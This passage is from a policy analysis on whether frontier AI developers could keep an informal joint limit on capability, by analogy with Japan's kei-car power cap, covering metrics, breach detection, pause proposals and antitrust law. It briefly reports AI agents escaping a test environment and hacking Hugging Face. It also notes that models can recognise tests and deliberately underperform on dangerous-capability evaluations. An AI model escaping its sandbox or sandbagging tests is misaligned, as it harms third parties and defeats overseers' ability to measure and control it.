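| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

Loss in these models is much like engine displacement, which hardly changed while Suzuki more than doubled the power of its kei engine. Developers under a loss limit would similarly put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic warns of this, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think further training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

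A developer could also make its model's loss look worse than it is, much as a carmaker could list a 330 hp sports car at 280 PS. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, such as using training data that spoils a model's predictions in a way that is hard to reverse.

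Even when developers report their figures honestly, the figures are hard to compare, because developers split text into pieces differently and test on different data. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can only be compared by shape. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily solve this by testing everyone on the same dataset. Despite their objections to a loss limit, they would support one if a reasonable third party ran it, since developers could amend it as they found its flaws.

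#### Compute, benchmarks and releases

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to define. But better methods let developers achieve more with the same amount, so a limit would grow looser every year unless somebody kept lowering it. Rivals would also struggle to police the limit using their own estimates. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

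Benchmarks come closest to measuring what matters, because they test a model after all its training. Their weakness is that the score depends on how somebody runs the test. METR's notes include a survey of measures for agents whose performance changes with the money spent on running them, so a developer could report a low score from a cheap run. Some models can also tell what kind of test they are taking. METR's researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models increasingly distinguish the two. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which no car engine could do on a test bench. (Some car software has come close, as the emissions scandals showed.)

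Releases are the easiest thing to see, because developers have to tell customers about their products. But frontier capability also includes models that developers don't release, and these may be the most important ones if AI is speeding up research.

| What to limit | Main attraction | What it misses | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Simple to define | Better training methods | Understate the calculations used |
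| Pretraining loss | One number that has tracked progress for years | Reinforcement learning | Spoil the model's predictions in harmless ways |
| Benchmark scores | Tests the finished model | Abilities outside the test | Report a cheap or weak run |
| Release | Public from the first day | Internal models | Use the stronger model in-house |

The kei makers set their limit at the output of the strongest car on sale. The natural equivalent for AI developers seems to be "no better than today's best model", which works only if everyone knows which model is best. A complete stop may be a stronger focal point, just as "no gas" was easier to settle on than "some gas". Developers could stop pretraining new models without agreeing on how capable those models would have been. But they would give up far more than under a limit near the present level, so they would also be more tempted to break the agreement.

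### Could rivals detect a breach?

Rivals can detect a breach within days if it involves a public release, but they may not learn about an internal model for months. OpenAI's loss chart includes a model it hasn't released, and the lowest point on Anthropic's chart represents a system it uses internally. Rivals know about both because the companies chose to publish the charts. Pachocki admits that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which is a good reason for other companies not to publish.

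Confirming that a company has stopped doing something is even harder. Anthropic says it moved its next pretraining run from November to January, and its rivals have no obvious way to check. According to Gangwar, the company is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. An outsider would need access to Anthropic's internal systems to know whether it observed the wait.

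Outside inspectors could close much of this gap. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside AI companies, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept such evaluators whether or not its rivals do. The NSA already examines unreleased American models, so the government could in principle tell each company whether the others were keeping to a limit.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can also learn of a breach from employees. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this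 and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, especially when foreign governments want to steal it. But either way, employees now have more reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, including those who evaluate the company's models.

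Stigler's formula for secret price cuts shows why this matters. Suppose 500 people know that their company has broken a limit, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone tells falls to 39%. These numbers are invented, and employees' decisions influence each other, but a large staff protects a limit only if people feel able to speak. A kei maker's rivals don't depend on informers, because they can buy the car and test it.

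### Are there few enough parties?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. There are fewer of them than there are kei makers, and their long-term spending commitments suggest they plan to stay. If the limit applied only to them, this condition would clearly hold.

Developers just behind the leaders make a similar agreement difficult. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and some experts put the gap nearer 90 days. If the leaders stopped completely, Chinese developers that kept going could catch up within a year. Many of them publish their weights, so customers everywhere could use their models, much as German drivers could buy a Porsche without a limiter.

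American companies already use Chinese AI models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies chose Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. A company that has built its products on such a model could adopt a stronger version with little effort.

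#### The dispute over distillation

How much this threatens a limit depends on why Chinese models have kept up. One explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

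Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports disagreement about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique.

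If the official is right, a limit among American developers would be more likely to hold than it seems. Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy, so they would slow down as they approached the leaders. If distillation is only one factor, they could pass the limit on their own. Nobody can tell which is true until the leaders stop, and a leader that guesses wrong may lose its position.

#### Would a newcomer behave like BYD?

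BYD kept to 64 PS in a market where officials approve each model and decide on subsidies. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights needs no such approval. A limit also doesn't affect that developer until it reaches the frontier, so it can catch up while the leaders wait.

A newcomer could still choose to keep a limit. Moonshot chose to remove hacking material from its training data, so newcomers sometimes give something up for safety. The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. If the American government instead offered market access to any developer that kept a limit, a newcomer would have reasons to comply similar to BYD's. But the offer would affect only part of the world market, and China's government might object to a limit that American companies had chosen.

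There may also be more newcomers than the sums in Anthropic's filing suggest. If the company trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed, other developers might reach the same level for less money than they expected.

### Can developers compete in other ways?

AI developers already compete hard on price. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Developers could also compete on speed, reliability, privacy and how well their models fit into a customer's work. The popularity of cheap Chinese models shows that many companies don't need the most capable model, just as most kei buyers don't choose a turbo.

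Under a limit on overall capability, this competition would do little harm and could help customers. It would be less safe under a limit on one ingredient of capability, as with loss and reinforcement learning. Research into cheaper models is a harder case, because a method that halves the cost of building a model would usually also let a developer build a better one for the original cost. Kei makers face a milder version of this problem, since more torque at low speeds makes a car livelier without making its engine rev faster.

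### Would a breach cost the whole industry?

The obvious shared loss is a disaster caused by AI. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Kei makers never faced a comparable danger from a rival's engine. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a large enough danger makes restraint worthwhile even for a selfish company.

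But each company may trust its own precautions and doubt that its breach could cause the disaster. Mowshowitz also finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. That may be reasonable in a document for investors, but it makes the filing weak evidence that fear of disaster governs the company's decisions.

A smaller accident could still hurt every developer by turning the public and politicians against the industry. That makes light regulation the closest thing AI developers have to the kei tax privilege.

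### Is light regulation a privilege worth protecting?

Frontier developers face some rules. METR's notes list California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice. Much stricter rules are possible. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it, but Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

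Public opinion could help such a law. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. However, German drivers' support for an autobahn speed limit has not led to one, which suggests that polls are a poor guide to what legislators will do.

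State legislators have made a request that looks more like a ministry's encouragement of self-restraint. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on frontier developers to agree on a way to pace development that third parties could verify, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. The five signatories sponsored laws in New York, Illinois and California, so developers have reason to take them seriously. The legislators don't see such an agreement as a replacement for government action. But they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, and they name no penalty for ignoring the request, whereas Japanese ministries could at least delay a car model's approval.

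The comparison with the kei tax breaks down in three places:

- **Some developers want the law.** Every kei maker wanted to keep the tax break. Amodei, by contrast, advocates a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on using new models to improve AI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The threat of a rule can't deter a company that is asking for one, though even Anthropic might fear a much harsher law.
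- **The law may come anyway.** If voters already want a strict law, one company's breach may add little to the risk of it, and so the law does little to deter the breach.
- **An outsider could trigger it.** A Chinese open-weight model might cause the accident that leads Congress to act, and American developers would bear most of the consequences however careful they had been.

The threat of a stricter rule does have some force, because developers have made enormous investments that depend on their being allowed to continue. It would have more if officials said plainly which behaviour would bring such a rule and which would avoid it. The American government can also restrict foreign products whose makers ignore the limit, which no Japanese ministry needed to do, but it has very little authority over the Chinese developers themselves.

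### How the conditions compare

These judgements apply to a limit on frontier capability as a whole, including unreleased models. A narrower limit, such as the pause on code-breaking research, could meet some of the conditions better.

| Condition | Kei makers | AI developers | Reason for the judgement on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach gains little | Met | Absent | Customers pay for capability, and a lead could become permanent if AI automates research |
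| Rivals detect a breach fast | Met for rated power | Absent | Releases are public, but rivals can't see internal models or confirm a pause |
| Credible penalty or shared loss | Probably met, through the tax privilege | Partly met | A disaster or a strict law would hurt everyone, but each company may doubt that its own breach would cause either |
| Few, lasting parties | Met | Partly met | Three companies lead, with Chinese developers about 3 to 12 months behind |
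| Obvious number | Met | Absent | Compute, loss and benchmarks each miss part of capability, and a complete stop would cost far more |
| Other ways to compete | Met | Met | Developers can compete on price, speed and service, though some of that research also raises capability |
| Authority in the background | Met | Partly met | American officials can press domestic developers but have little power over Chinese ones |

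## What joint limits on AI have been proposed, and would they be legal?

Rivals can keep an informal limit more easily when breaking it would gain them little, breaches are detected quickly and there is an obvious number to set as the limit. AI developers lack these three conditions. Several proposals would partly fill the gaps with tests, auditors or contracts. But the features that would make a joint limit work also make it easier for a court to rule it an illegal agreement between competitors.

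### A request for the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the American government. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

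The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement had more than 1,200 signers within about a day and more than 1,300 by 4 August, when Congressman Gottheimer announced his support in Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A count quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). The statement had strong support among senior researchers, but most employees at these companies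 didn't sign it, for whatever reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic pointed to its June research on self-improving AI.

Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

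Amodei (2026) went further that September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

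Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping a limit. If the kei makers had only promised to raise power more slowly, each would have had to guess what the others meant by "more slowly".

### The case against slowing down

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers answer that the effort has to be international, but nobody has shown that China would agree or that others could verify its compliance.

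Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signers of bad faith. He wrote that the companies were theirs and they could simply stop. This is partly fair, since Anthropic later delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. But a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended stop, and Sinofsky's point doesn't show that one company could sustain an open-ended stop.

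Other critics suspect that large developers want rules to keep smaller competitors out. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. A ceiling near today's best models would let followers catch up with the leaders. Expensive licences and audits that applied to everyone would be much more effective at keeping smaller competitors out.

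Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the statement. He and Jensen Huang of Nvidia fear that tight control would put AI in the hands of a few gatekeepers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both have a commercial interest in rapid development, Huang because Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on. But their worry is reasonable, because a group of companies that can decide how fast AI advances could use that power for other purposes.

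A slowdown might also hurt the wider economy. Axios attributes about 40% of the American stock market's value to expectations about AI, so many people outside the industry could lose money if AI development suddenly stopped.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the statement as too weak. He thinks its signers played down the danger of human extinction, and that better security and oversight would help little once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

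### Pausing when a model fails a test

The most detailed proposal for a joint limit is older than any of these statements. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that developers stop when tests show that a model is dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
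2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

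Developers would therefore only have to agree on which test results are too dangerous, not on how capable AI may become in general. That is still difficult, and Alaga and Schuett don't settle where the threshold should be or which models count as similar.

The Hugging Face hack shows why the threshold matters. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the hack might have crossed the "critical" level in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI didn't confirm whether it had, so a rival that had promised to pause whenever OpenAI's models failed wouldn't have known whether it had to.

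Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which supply different missing conditions.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Missing condition it helps to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after they publish test results | The public and whistleblowers | A penalty, but only embarrassment |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The developers themselves | A credible penalty, through contractual fines |
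| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Fast detection, and one threshold for everyone |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator that can investigate and fine | An authority that can bind unwilling developers |

They consider the voluntary version the easiest to introduce and the least useful. They think the mutual auditor best combines usefulness with a realistic chance of adoption, though they eventually want a legal requirement. The "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that Bores and colleagues requested in September 2026 falls between the second and third versions.

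None of the versions makes a breach unattractive in itself. Contractual fines could, if they were large enough. In the carmakers' example, where a breach raises one year's profit from 10 to 16, any fine above 6 would remove the gain. But a developer that expected a permanent lead might willingly pay billions. Courts in many countries also rarely force a company to keep a contract, and usually only make it pay for the damage.

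The scheme could also create new ways to cheat. A developer that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to delay a rival about to overtake it. Alaga and Schuett suggest open testing and protection for whistleblowers as remedies.

In 2023 they thought a short pause wouldn't let Chinese companies catch up meaningfully, partly because those companies lacked chips. That argument is weaker now, because Chinese models are perhaps 3 to 12 months behind and a six-month pause could matter a great deal. The scheme also bars members from publishing the weights of frontier models, so many Chinese developers would have to change how they do business to join.

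### Narrower limits and conditional promises

Developers would find it easier to give up one dangerous ability than progress in general. The pause in code-breaking research is the closest real example. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions possible limits on AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level.

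Developers give up less under a narrow limit, so they have less to gain by breaking it. A narrow limit also targets the danger more directly than a limit on computing power does. But developers would need tests that a company couldn't cheat, and Finke notes that they don't have them. They might also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Finally, abilities tend to improve together. A model that gets better at mathematics will probably also get better at finding weaknesses in encryption, so a limit on finding those weaknesses may not hold without some limit on mathematical ability.

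Another approach is to promise restraint only if rivals show it too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to join a slowdown or pause if its closest competitors did the same and could prove it, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). The pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries. They would also need to agree in advance what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

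Much earlier, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project values safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI doesn't say how to measure that chance or how to decide which projects value safety enough, so it could always find a reason not to act.

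Conditional promises suit a stag hunt, but if every developer promises to stop after the others have stopped, nobody goes first. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to stop on a set date or after an event they could all see. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused, which suggests that a general appeal achieves little.

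### When should a limit end?

The kei limit has no known end date. That may have suited the carmakers, but AI developers would be giving up far more and would want to know how long a limit would last.

Finke looked at the terms of several treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none of them lists goals that would end the treaty once countries had met them. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. He then compared possible conditions for relaxing an international limit on the computing power used in training. Each has a weakness:

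- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the last months preparing to race.
- **Approval by experts** could follow the real danger more closely. Governments may not accept the experts' view of which risks matter most, though.
- **A period without accidents** is weak evidence, because models under the limit may be safe when stronger ones aren't. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

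Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries hadn't agreed on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and are meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. That may be too slow. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so an outsider could make a lot of progress before anyone had the right to react. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke wouldn't include a right to leave.

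A known end date can also weaken restraint before that date arrives, as in other repeated games with a fixed end. If members expect each other to drop the limits in the last period, they have less reason to keep them in the period before, and so on back to the first. Finke's possible extension would reduce this problem, because members couldn't be sure that the fifth year was the last.

The state legislators would end restraint once safety work had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. This is a sensible goal, but it can't serve as an exit condition until somebody decides how to measure it.

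### A treaty without trust

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a formal alternative that relies more on inspection than on trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, first released in 2025) proposes stopping progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries, using sanctions if necessary.

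The draft sets limits in FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run. Countries would ban runs above 10²⁴, require approval for and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could ignore smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the level at which the ban starts. The kei makers set their limit at the power of the strongest car on sale, whereas this limit would be well below training runs that developers have already completed.

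Since better methods can make up for less computing power, countries would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and useful technology, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it. The halt could last decades. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years if only the United States and China did.

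The treaty would set a numerical limit and provide for inspections and penalties, all of which would be hard to achieve through an informal understanding. But it would require the most cooperation from governments when trust between them is lowest. An informal limit could start within weeks if companies were allowed to agree on one.

### Would an understanding break American law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement needn't be written or enforceable, so a gentleman's agreement can be just as illegal as a contract. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the Justice Department's definition of an agreement, which includes any "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors.

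However, companies may watch each other and behave alike as long as they haven't agreed to. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to break antitrust law. Nobody has documented whether the kei makers settled on 64 PS in a committee or each guessed that the others would stop there. If they had sold their cars in America, guessing would have been legal, but settling it in a committee might not have been.

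Courts can also infer an agreement from the circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and demanded the same restrictions. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without evidence that the distributors had talked to each other. It reasoned that each had gone along with the plan knowing that it needed all of them to take part.

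Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's promise to pause if others do concerns safety rather than prices, but it is also a public offer that depends on what rivals do.

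#### How the design changes the risk

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A pause is an agreement to restrict output, at least in form. Felstead finds that the risk depends on which version of coordinated pausing developers choose:

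- **Voluntary pausing** carries little risk, because each developer decides alone.
- **A pausing agreement** carries a high risk, since the developers promise each other to hold back products.
- **A mutual auditor** is easier to defend, especially if it uses objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- **A legal requirement** carries none, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy.

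Commitments, notifications and penalties all make a limit more reliable, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists. Developers who leave them out to reduce their legal risk therefore get a limit that is less likely to hold.

#### Why safety is a weak defence

A judge might not be sympathetic to an agreement among AI developers even if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

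Because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, the Court did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. An industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who say that racing makes their products unsafe would be making much the same argument.

They could argue that their case is different because an AI disaster could harm people who never bought anything from the company, and because a pause after a failed test is narrower than a general ban on competing. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to such an agreement. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled. A company that lost could owe customers three times their losses, and state officials could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

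Six days after the developers' joint show of support for slowing down, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case is called *Buist v. Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, 2026). Four executives who publicly hold the same opinion haven't necessarily made an agreement, and subscribers may struggle to show what they lost within a week. But the case will probably make company lawyers more cautious whatever its result.

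### What could make a joint limit legal?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer rules for how companies discuss safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate on whether an exemption is needed or whether courts can already recognise narrow, genuine safety cooperation.

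Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He describes several narrower tools, though most of them fit the sharing of information better than a pause.

| Tool | What it offers | Main weakness for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it plans to sue over a proposed arrangement | It can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and FTC | A public statement that they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement | They don't bind private plaintiffs or states |
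| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and a way to avoid triple damages | It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products |
| Exemption for sharing information | Protection for warnings about dangerous models | It wouldn't clearly cover the pause that follows |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence for voluntary agreements that the president approves | They must serve national defence |
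| A law that requires a pause | Complete protection for companies that comply | Congress would have to pass it |

A business review letter is the quickest option to try, because developers need only describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked because they fear a refusal to say, which would leave them more exposed than before. A favourable letter about a mutual auditor would be valuable even though it wouldn't bind anyone.

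Congress could also amend the research law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. A 2015 law that lets companies warn each other about cyberattacks is a model for the information exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models.

The Defense Production Act may be the best legal basis for a narrow limit. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to let competitors coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Protecting the country's encryption is clearly a matter of national defence, so officials could turn the request to pause code-breaking research into such an agreement. A general slowdown would be harder to justify this way, and the president would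 have to support it.

Without some formal step like these, official encouragement gives companies little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said officials couldn't grant immunity that Congress hadn't provided. If the NSA's request led developers to agree with each other, and not just with the agency, the request alone might not protect them.

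### Europe's emissions cartel

European law deals even more directly with limits on technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example.

In July 2021 the European Commission applied this to German carmakers. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should drive between refills, and reached a shared understanding of how much AdBlue it would use on average. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete by doing so.

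The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel for restricting only technical development, without fixing prices or sharing markets.

A joint limit on frontier capability would also be a promise not to compete on technical performance. The developers couldn't defend it by arguing that they still competed on price or that each of them met every legal standard. Discussing the limit only among engineers wouldn't help either.

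But an AI limit would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement left people with dirtier air. European law allows for this difference better than American law does, because it can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

The Commission granted such an exemption in 1999 to washing machine makers that had agreed to stop selling their least efficient models. It accepted that cleaner air and lower electricity bills made up for the reduced choice. A capability limit would instead hold back the best products, so developers would have a stronger case for an agreement never to release a model without certain safeguards.

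Even in the emissions case, the Commission accepted the carmakers' joint work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and on quality standards for the liquid. AI developers could probably cooperate in a similar way on tests and measurement methods, as long as each decided for itself what to do with the results.

### How Japan treats self-restraint

Japan's Antimonopoly Act bans companies from jointly restricting prices, quantities, technology or products if this substantially restrains competition and is contrary to the public interest. As in America, a silent understanding can be enough to break the law. In a 1995 case about Toshiba Chemical, the Tokyo High Court held that a violation requires companies to recognise and accept each other's conduct, but doesn't require an explicit agreement.

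Calling a joint limit on engine power self-restraint doesn't by itself make it legal. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, published guidelines in 1995 for judging trade associations' voluntary rules. It considers whether a rule unfairly harms customers, discriminates between companies, or goes further than a legitimate purpose such as safety requires. Members must also be free to decide whether to follow the rule, and an association that forces them to comply is likely to have a legal problem.

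These guidelines may help explain why the kei limit has no written text and no known penalty. A limit in that form leaves the commission little to object to. If JAMA had threatened to punish a maker for selling an 80 PS car, it might have turned a tolerated custom into an offence. The legal risk would also be a good reason for the industry not to advertise its restraint, though there is no direct evidence that makers thought this way. None of the accounts of the kei limit mentions an investigation by the commission.

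A request from a ministry doesn't make an agreement legal either. Under the commission's 1994 guidelines on administrative guidance, the Act still applies to companies that act on a ministry's advice. This position goes back to the 1973 oil crisis, when MITI was guiding refiners on output and prices, and the commission brought criminal complaints over both.

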